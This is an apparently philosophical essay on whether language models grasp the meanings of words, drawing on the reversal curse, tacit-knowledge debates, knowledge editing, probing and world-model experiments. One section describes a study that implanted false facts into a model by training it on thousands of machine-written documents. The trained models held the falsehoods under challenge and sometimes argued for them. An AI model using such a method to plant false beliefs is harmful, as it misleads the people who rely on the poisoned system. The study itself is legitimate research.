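Anyone who knows the word "mother" can infer "Tom is Mary's child" from "Mary is Tom's mother". In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often failed to answer questions that seem to require only this step. They invented some celebrities and trained GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the name came first in training, the model supplied the description for a given name 50% of the time, but never the name for a given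 description. When the description came first, it supplied the name 96.7% of the time and the description 0.1%.

In another test, GPT-4 was asked about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it identified a parent 79% of the time. When asked about the children of the parents it had identified, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but failed to name Tom Cruise when asked who her son is.

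GPT-4 had no trouble making the inference when the original sentence was in the prompt. So its failure, which looks like ignorance of the role of "mother", was a difficulty with facts it had learned in training.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the two possible causes. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families, in which every father's child is a son. After a model had learned "A is the father of B", they could ask it either of two questions:

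- "Who is the son of A?" To answer this, the model has to know how "son" is related to "father", but A still comes before B, as in training.
- "Who is the father of B?" This uses the same relation as the original sentence, so the model only has to recall it, but in the opposite order.

With suitable training, the models correctly answered more than 95% of questions like the first. They did far worse on questions like the second, which require less knowledge of what the words mean. When the training text stated facts about people's jobs in both orders, the difference almost disappeared. A tester who asked only reversed questions would have concluded that the models didn't know what "father" means, when their weakness was in recalling facts out of order.

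After training on enough families, the models could also complete "A is the father of B. B is the son of …" with names absent from their training data. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sometimes do this by simple matching, since each prompt mentions so few people.

Some training methods reduce the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and with its words in reverse order, keeping names intact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid parts of sentences so that models sometimes had to work out the first name in a sentence from the rest. One such model correctly answered 45% of reversed questions about invented celebrities, compared with almost none after ordinary training.

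Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models seemed to store a fact and its reverse as separate entries. If they do, a model can answer in both directions without inferring one fact from the other, which is closer to reading from Block's tape than to reasoning. But the researchers looked only for simple, linear connections between the entries, so they may have missed a more complicated one.

A good test would also include reversals that a speaker should refuse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, a vixen is a mammal, but a mammal need not be a vixen. A model that learned to reverse every such sentence would no longer show the reversal curse, but it still would not know the inferential role of "is".

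### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is speakers' knowledge of their language, from performance, which is their actual use of it. Someone who knows English well may still lose track of a long sentence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction so that it doesn't assume that models have knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or have the competence but perform badly because they panic.

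They describe three ways in which a competent model might fail:

- The task may require some other ability. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that models did worse on tests with more such demands, and that small models suffered most. For instance, a model may give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied" and still answer wrongly when asked which is the better sentence.
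- The model may not have done enough computation. Many models fail at a problem if they have to answer at once and succeed if they can write out the steps first.
- Another process may interfere. A network that is learning modular addition can develop a general method and still give wrong answers for a while, because sums it memorised earlier get in the way.

The reversal curse fits this pattern, since the demand to recall names in an unfamiliar order hid an ability that other questions revealed. Some failures at generating examples in the Potemkin study may fit it too. But if "ideal conditions" may include any help we like, we could excuse every wrong answer this way. Even a speaker who knows nothing about vixens could count as competent, because he would answer correctly if first told the facts. A model's defenders should therefore name the obstacle and predict that its answers will improve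 when a tester removes it. Zhu and colleagues did this by keeping the names in the same order.

The distinction also matters for right answers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models an earlier set of the coloured-grid puzzles and asked them to state the rules they had used. They compared the results with unpublished data from a 2023 study in which people had done the same. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the numbers that stood for their colours, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

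In other puzzles, such rules gave the right answer. About 27% of the correct grids from OpenAI's o3 came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% for people. The comparison is rough, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the people's rules. When o3 worked from pictures instead of numbers, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. A score based on answers alone would have overestimated what o3 understood when it worked from numbers and underestimated it when it worked from pictures.

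An unintended rule isn't always a sign of mimicry. Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a strategy unlike ours can't be real competence. They judge a strategy by whether it is general. Gemini's rule failed on the next grid, so it wasn't general.

### Experts who reject elementary inferences

So far, we have assumed that some answers are wrong for anyone who knows the word. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that a person can understand any sentence or inference, however elementary, without accepting it. His examples include "Every vixen is a vixen".

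Williamson imagines two native speakers who reject "Every vixen is a vixen". Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" can be true only if there is at least one F, and he believes a conspiracy theory on which there are no foxes. Stephen thinks that statements about borderline cases of vague words are neither true nor false, and some distant ancestors of foxes were borderline cases of vixens. He concludes that the sentence isn't true. Both men otherwise talk about foxes much as we do, and they can follow and answer our objections. They seem to understand the sentence and to be wrong about it.

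There is a real case involving *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "If A, then B". In 1985, the American logician Vann McGee published a supposed counterexample. Before the 1980 presidential election, Ronald Reagan was ahead in the polls, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was second, and another Republican, John Anderson, was far behind. Consider this argument:

1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
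2. A Republican will win.
3. So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

People had good reason to believe the first two statements but not the third, because Carter would almost certainly win if Reagan lost. Most logicians think McGee was wrong about the rule, but nobody thinks he didn't know what "if" means.

This is a problem for inferentialists such as the American philosopher Paul Boghossian, who held that being disposed to reason by *modus ponens* is part of having the concept "if". McGee objected to *modus ponens* only where the conclusion is itself a conditional, so Boghossian could defend his view by saying that understanding "if" requires accepting only the simpler cases. Williamson can answer that some equally expert logician might come to doubt those too.

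An inferentialist could also say that Peter means something different by "every". But Peter thinks he is describing the word that everybody uses. If we convinced him that his theory was false, he would say that he had been wrong about vixens, not that he had learned a new word. Or perhaps Peter still feels inclined to accept the sentence, but his theory overrides the inclination. That may be true of recent converts, but after years of believing his theory he might no longer feel it.

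I think a better reply is to drop the claim that any particular inference is compulsory. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* describes Williamson's target as a "strict" link, on which a person understands "vixen" only if she assents to "Vixens are female foxes". The paper treats this as one way among others to connect understanding with assent. An inferentialist can instead say that a speaker must accept enough of a word's role, though no particular part is required. Williamson's own examples give this some support, since Peter and Stephen seem to understand "vixen" largely because they get so much else right.

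Brandom's version of inferentialism has another answer. On this version, a role consists of what speakers ought to infer, so Peter can know the role of "every" without accepting all of it if he knows what other people will hold him to. He knows this, because he can say exactly which inferences we will draw and why he thinks we are mistaken.

### Testing without a compulsory question

If no single inference is compulsory, a tester might simply count. Suppose that a test of "vixen" has 20 questions and anyone with at most three wrong answers passes. The number of different ways to pass is

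$$\binom{20}{0} + \binom{20}{1} + \binom{20}{2} + \binom{20}{3} = 1 + 20 + 190 + 1140 = 1351.$$

Probably only a few of these patterns of answers would come from someone with an intelligible view about vixens. If we just count mistakes, we treat Peter like a speaker who makes three unconnected ones.

A tester can do better by checking whether a speaker's mistakes follow a consistent pattern. Peter should also reject "Every unicorn is a unicorn" but accept "If anything is a vixen, it is a vixen". Stephen should accept "Every even number is an even number", because even numbers have no borderline cases. Their unusual answers let a tester predict others. Asking them for reasons also helps, but the predictions are better evidence because a speaker may invent a reason afterwards.

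Wrong answers are more suspicious if no coherent alternative view connects them. GPT-4o rejected nearly a third of its own examples, and not because it held an unusual theory of rhyme. Even then, a tester has to rule out carelessness and the other obstacles that Millière and Rathkopf describe. A wrong answer counts most strongly against knowledge of a role if the speaker has no such view and keeps making the mistake even when the tester makes the question as easy as possible in every other respect.

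### A new theorem as evidence

Right answers have a different weakness, because the speaker may have stored them. The clearest way to rule this out is to ask a question that nobody has answered before. The invariant subspace problem in mathematics had been open for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a post on the Spanish mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026), reports that in December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles it.

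The problem concerns operators, which turn one vector into another. When a globe spins, points on its axis stay on the axis and points in the plane of the equator stay in that plane, so the axis and the plane are invariant subspaces of the rotation. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. A closed subspace contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its vectors. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace. According to the blog, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

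The problem had been open for decades, so the model can't have copied a known solution from its training text. Blind luck is also implausible. If a proof has 100 steps and there are 50 possible moves at each, there are about $10^{170}$ sequences, far too many for a program to try one by one until the checker accepts one. Whatever found the proof must have had some way of choosing promising steps.

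The proof is strong evidence that the model can reason with "bounded", "closed" and "subspace" in ways that depend on their inferential roles. It is hard to see how a model that had learned only which words tend to occur together could produce five pages in which every conclusion follows. The proof is also stronger evidence than a high score on a published test, where stored answers and shortcuts are always possible. A sceptic can still say that the model combined familiar techniques in a new way, but human mathematicians do this too, and it counts as mimicry only if the combination was guided by something other than what follows from what.

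We learn much less from the proof about how the model reasons. A system could search for a proof in ways quite unlike a mathematician's and produce the same five pages. That difference would not matter to Dummett, and Block's objection to his machine would not apply, because choosing among so many possible steps is very different from looking up a reply on a tape. We also couldn't tell from a correct classical proof whether its author reads "there is" as Tom does or as Clara does.

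Someone who thinks that a speaker must be answerable for its claims can accept the proof and still deny that the model asserted anything. The objection makes little practical difference here, because mathematicians can check the argument themselves, and its validity doesn't depend on its source. If the model had given only the answer, they would have to rely on its authority.

The proof also doesn't show whether the model knows ordinary words. If a human mathematician had found the counterexample, we would assume that she could tell haikus from other poems and that, once she had learned who Tom Cruise's mother is, she could say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. We would assume this because of what we know about people, which is also why a teacher can trust a correct definition. The same inference is unsafe for a model, whose abilities may be combined differently. A proof about operators tests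 little knowledge of foxes, families or the taste of salt, so testers still need separate questions to find out whether the model understands a word like "vixen".

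## Evidence from learning, correction and internal structure

A speaker who answers twenty questions about vixens correctly may be using one piece of knowledge for all twenty or a separate piece for each. The score is the same either way, but when the speaker learns something, forgets something or accepts a correction, the answers should change together in the first case and not in the second. The British philosopher Gareth Evans worked out this idea in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), using a language small enough to write out in full.

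### A language of 100 sentences

Evans's language has ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". Every sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. "Fa" means that John is bald, "Fb" that Harry is bald, and "Ga" that John is happy. Two theories of their meanings are:

- A list of 100 axioms, each of which gives the meaning of one sentence.
- A set of 21 axioms. Ten of them give what the names stand for, ten give what the predicates apply to, and the last says that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to whatever its name stands for.

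The two theories agree on the meaning of each of the 100 sentences, so a test on those sentences could never show that a speaker knew one theory and not the other.

Evans took each of these axioms to describe a disposition in the speaker rather than a belief. By a disposition he meant an inner state that causes a whole pattern of responses. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out the definition. A speaker tacitly knows that "a" stands for John if she has a state that causes her, whenever she hears "a" with a predicate whose meaning she tacitly knows, to judge that the sentence is true if and only if that predicate applies to John.

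A speaker who fits the list has 100 such states. One who fits the second theory has 20, one for each word. Two of these states operate whenever she understands a sentence, and each contributes to her understanding of ten sentences.

| What happens | Speaker with 100 states | Speaker with 20 states |
|---|---|---|
| She learns a new name, "k", from the sentence "Fk" | Understands one new sentence | Understands ten new sentences |
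| One of her states fails | Loses one sentence | Loses ten sentences |
| Someone tells her that "a" in "Fa" stands for Jack | Changes one sentence | Changes ten sentences |

Suppose a teacher covers only the ten sentences about John and the ten about being bald, which makes 19 because "John is bald" is in both groups. A speaker with 20 states can then work out the other 81, while a speaker with 100 would have to learn each of them separately. The two speakers would also lose sentences differently. If the speaker with 20 states lost one state, all ten sentences containing the corresponding word would go. If the speaker with 100 states lost ten sentences at random, the chance that they would all share a word is about one in 865 billion.

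### Storing a list that fails like a theory

The philosopher Martin Davies developed Evans's proposal into a general requirement that the structure of a theory of meaning mirror the causal structure of the speaker's competence. But he thought that evidence from learning and loss was not enough to establish that structure. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes his example of a speaker who stores the meanings of all 100 sentences in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, and when a supply fails, she loses every sentence that contains a certain word, just as a speaker with 20 states would, even though she has only a list.

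Davies's explanation is that the nutrients have nothing to do with the information in the cells. Correcting the speaker shows this. If someone tells her that "Fa" is about Jack, she changes one cell and still takes "Ga" to be about John.

The blog post discusses whether a similar trick could also imitate revision, for example through wiring that copied any correction to the other cells in the same row. This wiring would carry what the speaker learned about "a" in one sentence to every other sentence containing "a", which is very close to having a single state for "a". Imitating more kinds of change would make the list work even less like a set of separate entries.

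Davies also used revision to separate the theory with 21 axioms from one with 20, which builds the combination of words into each predicate instead of giving it a separate axiom. Suppose everyone agreed to use each sentence to deny what it used to assert. A speaker with a separate rule for combining words could make this change once, but a speaker without one would have to make it ten times, once for each predicate.

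### Wright's objections and the crane

Wright grants that data about learning and loss would be highly significant, but doubts that they support a theory of meaning. One could keep the list of 100 axioms and add causal claims, such as that a single brain state helps explain the speaker's understanding of every sentence that contains "a". This would account for the same data without mentioning what "a" stands for. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Alexander Miller replied that a theory that has to yield the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms are about. The dispute makes little difference to a tester, since both descriptions predict that the speaker will gain or lose understanding of the ten sentences about John together.

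Wright also noticed that Evans has only 20 states for 21 axioms. Tacitly knowing a name, as Evans defines it, already includes knowing how to combine it with predicates, so no separate state corresponds to the last axiom. The definition is also circular, because it explains knowledge of a name by what a speaker does with the predicates she knows, and knowledge of a predicate by what she does with the names she knows. Wright accepts that we normally think of understanding a word this way, but he objects that we should be able to say when a disposition will show itself without relying on other dispositions defined in terms of it. A tester faces a milder form of this problem. A speaker who misunderstands "Fa" may be wrong about either word, and the tester has to try "Ga" and "Fb" to find out which.

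The philosopher Jon Cogburn objected that Evans's definition would credit a flying crane with tacit knowledge of aerodynamics. Something in the bird causes it to adjust its wings to the wind in many situations, and the adjustments fit the laws of aerodynamics. If tacit knowledge requires only an inner state that produces the pattern a theory describes, the crane seems to have it.

Evans could reply that he never meant tacit knowledge to be knowledge in the ordinary sense. He compares a rat that avoids a poisonous food with a person who believes that the food is poisonous. The rat can only avoid the food, but the person can also warn her family, take tiny daily doses to build up resistance, or poison an enemy, depending on what else she wants and believes. Tacit knowledge of a word is more like the rat's state, because it is used only in speaking and understanding. *Tacit knowledge of theories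 of meaning?* concludes that it is not knowledge at all, since it has no connection with reasons or justification. That conclusion would also answer the crane example, but it would leave open what Evans's evidence has to do with knowing a meaning.

Wright prefers a comparison with homing pigeons. To explain how they find their way, we would first write a program that turns what a pigeon can sense into directions for flying home, and then investigate whether pigeons embody it. Nobody would conclude that the birds know the program. Wright suggests treating a theory of meaning the same way, and sees no reason why each axiom should correspond to exactly one brain state. He admits that philosophers still have to explain what it is for a system to "embody" information.

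### Still evidence from behaviour

Although Evans's proposal is about inner states, most of his evidence comes from what speakers say. A follower of Dummett can welcome this evidence, because a behavioural test can include teaching and correction. Such a test can examine the capacity to learn, so two speakers who would respond differently to the same lesson already differ observably. The speaker with the list is only a partial mimic, because her response to a lesson would show that she is mimicking.

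To observe loss, unlike learning, a tester has to wait for an illness or cause some damage, and only the result shows in the speaker's answers. No lesson that fits into an hour would expose Block's machine as a mimic, but erasing a short stretch of its tape would, because the machine would lose only a few of its replies about vixens.

Evans thought that an account of the brain would settle which theory a speaker fits. Wright thinks Evans had this backwards, because patterns of learning and loss would determine which account of the brain we accepted. If a neuroscientist claimed that each of the 100 sentences had its own state, but patients always lost sentences ten at a time, we would suspect the neuroscientist had divided up the brain wrongly.

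### Davies's three conditions and the Eiffel Tower

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. Davies had set out three conditions in 1990, when he was asking whether neural networks could follow rules:

- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs represent something.
- *Causal systematicity*: when several steps from input to output share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism in the system is responsible for all of them.
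- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs that share this meaning also share a physical property, which makes the system send them to that mechanism.

Budding illustrates them with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". If the network is causally systematic, one mechanism completes both "The Eiffel Tower is in …" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to …", and another completes sentences about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give the same answers but would fail the second condition.

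The first condition is easy to meet. Budding considers it met because a model's inputs and outputs are words, which conventionally stand for things. The condition excludes the crane, since gusts of wind don't represent anything, but a pocket calculator meets it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that it also assumes that a model's words have meaning when the model produces them, which they deny.

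Davies thought that neural networks would fail the third condition. A network represents "coffee" by a slightly different pattern in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the inputs have no exact property in common. Budding proposes a weaker condition, on which inputs with similar meanings need only have similar vectors. The weaker condition may be unnecessary for a single word, since a language model starts from the same vector for "coffee" in both phrases, as it does with "bat". It matters more for paraphrases that share few words. But similar vectors don't guarantee that a network will use the same mechanism, or that it will keep different facts separate, because similarity comes in degrees and the Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are also similar in many ways.

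The evidence must therefore come mainly from the second condition. Budding draws it from a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues. They first disrupted a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, until it no longer completed a sentence correctly. Then they restored the activations bit by bit to see which ones brought back the right answer. This pointed to certain middle layers, which seemed to work like a store of keys and values, with "Eiffel Tower" as the key and facts about the tower as the value. The researchers calculated a new value that would produce "Rome" and wrote it into the model's weights.

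If one mechanism produces all the model's answers about where the tower is, this edit should change all of them and leave its answers about other facts unchanged. It largely did. The model's answers to paraphrases of the original sentence also changed, and most unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding describes a similar edit that changed the tower's location to Berlin, after which the model's output included passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

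However, neither result was perfect, and a later experiment by Hase and colleagues weakened the link between locating a fact and changing it. Edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well as edits where the first method had located the fact. An edit can evidently override an answer without replacing whatever originally produced it. Budding acknowledges this and adds that a fact might be spread over several layers and that the same parts of a network often serve several purposes. She calls the evidence preliminary.

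Knowing this fact is also different from knowing an inferential role. Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome is wrong about the tower but may understand "in" perfectly. She shows that understanding by inferring, for example, that the tower is in Italy and that visitors won't find it in Paris. Paraphrases of the original sentence hardly test whether she can make such inferences.

### Does a changed fact change what follows from it?

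*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) tests whether changing a fact in a model also changes what follows from it. For example, a model edited to say that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp should also say that he is the sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. The paper tests the leading editing methods using a collection of about 5,000 edits with various kinds of consequences. These methods often changed the fact itself without consistently changing what followed from it. Simply stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

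That last result makes it hard to attribute the failures to ignorance of words such as "sibling". The models reasoned better from a sentence in the prompt than from a fact stored in their weights, as GPT-4 did with reversed questions about mothers. If editing the weights damaged what a model had stored, its later failures would not show that it had never understood the words. The models were also much weaker than today's, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

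Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this kind of surgery with something closer to teaching. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Some were plausible, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to a new league in 2022. Others were absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The researchers used three methods:

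1. They stated the false fact in the model's instructions, choosing the most convincing of 20 versions.
2. They edited the weights directly with a recent successor to the method that had moved the Eiffel Tower.
3. They had another model write 40,000 documents that took the fact for granted, such as news articles and textbook chapters, and trained the model on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The invented documents came to about 20 million tokens.

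One false fact was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Besides asking about the temperature, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompting and documents produced answers that fitted the false facts, except the most absurd ones, but direct editing mostly did not. A model given documents about cubic gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

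Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the models would keep the false facts when challenged. In one test, they told a model that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued with it for four turns and pointed out contradictions. The prompted models often gave up the false fact, while those trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Letting a model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens made almost no difference, and it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers also told a model without this training to pretend that a fact was true. It answered ordinary questions well but did badly when asked to examine its own reasoning, so the trained models were probably doing more than pretending.

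The most useful result for a tester is that questions about a claim's distant consequences could tell a model that had learned to repeat the claim from one that had connected it with the rest of what it knew, while direct questions could not. The researchers always used 40,000 documents but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the same text. Models trained on these did about as well as the others on direct questions, but much worse on questions about the oven, the bakery and the budget.

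Still, the models may not have inferred all these consequences. Each set of documents started from a description of a world in which the fact was true, including some of the fact's implications. A document about hot ovens may well have mentioned safety or wear. To be sure that a model had inferred a consequence, a tester would first have to remove any mention of it from the documents. Some of the beliefs also held only in certain settings. The model with cubic gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find mistakes in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

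By Evans's standard, these implanted facts are more like a person's belief about poison than a rat's aversion to it, because the models used them in many kinds of task. The resemblance is incomplete, because the researchers chose the tasks and the models weren't pursuing goals of their own. Even so, Evans allowed tacit knowledge only a single use, so the evidence that a model has absorbed a fact can be more varied than the evidence that it tacitly knows a rule.

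### Predicting orbits without learning forces

Further training can also show what a model had already learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned only what Kepler knew or also what Newton knew. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the geometry of their orbits. Newton later explained the orbits by a force, and his theory also applied to problems that had nothing to do with planets.

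They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 would mean that they accounted for all the variation in the planets' positions. Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

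$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them. If the network had been using forces to predict positions, it should have needed few examples. For our own solar system it saw the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

With examples from about 10,000 solar systems, the researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions of the strength of the force. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was

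$$F \propto \cos\big(\cos(2.19\,m_1)\big),$$

which doesn't mention distance at all. When they gave a simpler system the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

The network may have been unable to work out a planet's mass from the positions, because a planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass hardly affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network two true values of the force from each new system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it too produced a nonsensical law. But the simpler system still had an advantage, because nobody had to teach it which quantities matter.

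A network's design may matter as much as its training. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a different kind of network did recover Newton's law of gravity, after its designers built in his laws of motion. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) also looks for the cause of the failure in a transformer's built-in biases, which it treats as a guide to the kind of world model the network learns.

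The experiment shows that a speaker can answer one kind of question almost perfectly without using the theory that an observer would naturally credit to them, and that a short lesson can reveal this when more questions of the same kind would not. The network's failure does not mean that it lacked a concept that good prediction requires. Kepler predicted orbits without Newton's concept of force, and he clearly knew what "planet" meant.

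### Lessons about boards

Vafa and colleagues call their method an inductive bias probe, because it tests how a learner extends a small amount of data. This is also what Wittgenstein's pupil revealed when he went on from 1000 to 1004. For a game or a puzzle with a definite set of states, the method uses two measures. Write $\phi(x)$ for the state that a sequence of moves $x$ leads to, and $\hat m(x)$ for what the model predicts about $x$ after a short lesson. Before rescaling, the measures are

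$$\text{respect} = P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{distinction} = P\big(\hat m(x) \ne \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big).$$

A model that represents sequences in terms of states should extend a lesson from one sequence to others that lead to the same state, but not indiscriminately to the rest. Similarly, a tester could teach someone an invented word for vixens and check whether she also applies it to female foxes but not to badgers.

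The researchers tried this with Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares. They had trained several models on lists of moves from 20 million games, and the models' first choice of move was legal about 90% of the time. For each lesson, the researchers labelled boards 0 or 1 at random, so different sequences of moves that produced the same board had the same label. After 100 examples, a model had to label other sequences. They ran 100 such lessons.

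On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for respect and 0.62 for distinction. A transformer of the same design that had never seen a game scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to play had not helped the first transformer generalise what it was taught about boards. The four other designs got better at respect after learning the game but worse at distinction.

The models seem to have grouped boards by which moves were legal next. When the researchers trained a model to draw the board, it often got some squares wrong but still drew a board with exactly the right legal moves. One would expect this of a system trained to predict the next move, since two boards with the same legal moves are equivalent for that task. A language model might similarly group claims by the text that usually follows them. A tester who suspected this would look for two claims that have different consequences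 but are usually followed by similar text.

The same group had earlier compared the continuations that a model already accepted after equivalent sequences of taxi directions. The new method adds a lesson first, but it is still a behavioural test because the tester only supplies examples and observes the answers. Training on the examples changes the network's weights, as a lesson presumably changes a child's brain, but the tester doesn't need to know which weights changed.

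### Probing and intervention

Researchers can also look for the inner states directly. In probing, they record a network's activations and train a simple program to read some property off them. If $h$ is the list of activations, a common kind of probe computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where training chooses the numbers in $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is close to 1 when the property is present and close to 0 when it is absent. A probe for truth, for example, learns from statements that are known to be true or false, and the researchers then apply it to others.

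A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but the network may never use it. Vafa and colleagues point out that if several descriptions of the state can be recovered from the same activations, probing can't show which one the network relies on. In Othello, a probe that classifies discs as black or white may get different results from one that classifies them as the current player's or the opponent's, although each description can be worked out from the other.

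Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements and applied it to models in which they had implanted false facts. It classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true, whether they came from prompting or from documents. But the prompted models often abandoned those falsehoods under pressure, so the probe may have detected what a model was treating as true for the moment.

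In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths in a smaller model. They trained new probes to tell true statements from false ones across these and 20 other topics, each time leaving out one topic to test on. The probes now classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but failed to flag all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about other plausible recent events. Slocum and colleagues warn that this classification doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a falsehood. The probes partly used how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

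An intervention tests whether a network uses the information, as when researchers erased grammatical number and the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects. The simplest kind removes from the activations whatever the probe was reading:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

After this change $w \cdot h'$ is zero for every input, so the probe gives the same output for all of them. If the network's answers are as good as before, it may not have been using the information, or it may have another copy elsewhere. An intervention can also put a network into a state that no text would produce, and its answers then show little about how it normally works.

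Evans could only hope that illness would provide evidence of loss. Researchers can get this evidence from a model by disabling one part, seeing which answers disappear together, and then restoring that part.

### What a shared cause would show

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz use findings of this kind to describe three levels of understanding. At the first, a model forms a feature, which is a direction in its activations that connects the different ways the same thing can appear. At the second, it connects features to represent facts and keeps track of changes. At the third, it stops relying on memorised facts and develops a circuit that connects them, as networks do when they learn the Clock or Pizza procedure for addition. For "vixen", the first level might be a single feature that responds to both "vixen"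 and "female fox", and the third might be a mechanism that derives consequences about any animal from its species and sex.

Beckmann and Queloz add that these forms of understanding are still very different from ours, because models often run several mechanisms in parallel for the same task. This is a problem for the view that knowing a role requires a single shared cause. A model might have one mechanism that recalls that vixens are female and another that infers it from a description. People may be like this too, since someone who has memorised that seven eights are fifty-six can usually also work it out. Wright's point about pigeons also applies here, since a brain or a network could embody a rule without having exactly one part for it.

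A shared cause is not sufficient for knowledge of a role either. A speaker who thinks that "vixen" means a male fox may have a single state that produces all her answers, and those answers will be wrong together. A single mechanism produces everything an AND-gate does, but few people would say that the gate knows what "and" means. A shared cause can count as knowledge of a role only if the answers it produces are right and there are enough of them to make up a role.

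If those conditions are met, an inferentialist who takes roles to consist of transitions between inner states can conclude that the model knows the role. An inferentialist who thinks a speaker must be answerable for its claims will say that researchers have only discovered how the behaviour comes about. They could find the same mechanism in a system whose words nobody treats as claims, just as they could find the program that guides a pigeon home. Beckmann and Queloz's evidence can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what knowing a role is, not about what is inside the model.

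If a model's answers share a cause, a tester can use some of them to predict others without knowing what the cause is. Suppose a tester has twenty questions about vixens, and the model answers the first five correctly. Those answers are good evidence about the other fifteen if all twenty have the same cause, but weak evidence if each has a separate cause.

Researchers could usefully apply this to the gap between definition and use in the Potemkin study. They could alter whatever state makes a model say that a haiku's middle line has seven syllables, so that it says eight, and then ask it to write a haiku. If the new poem's middle line also had eight, the definition and the poem would probably have a common cause, and the model's definitions would be evidence of how it uses the word. If the line still had seven, the definition and the use would have at least partly separate causes, and a tester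 would have to examine each.
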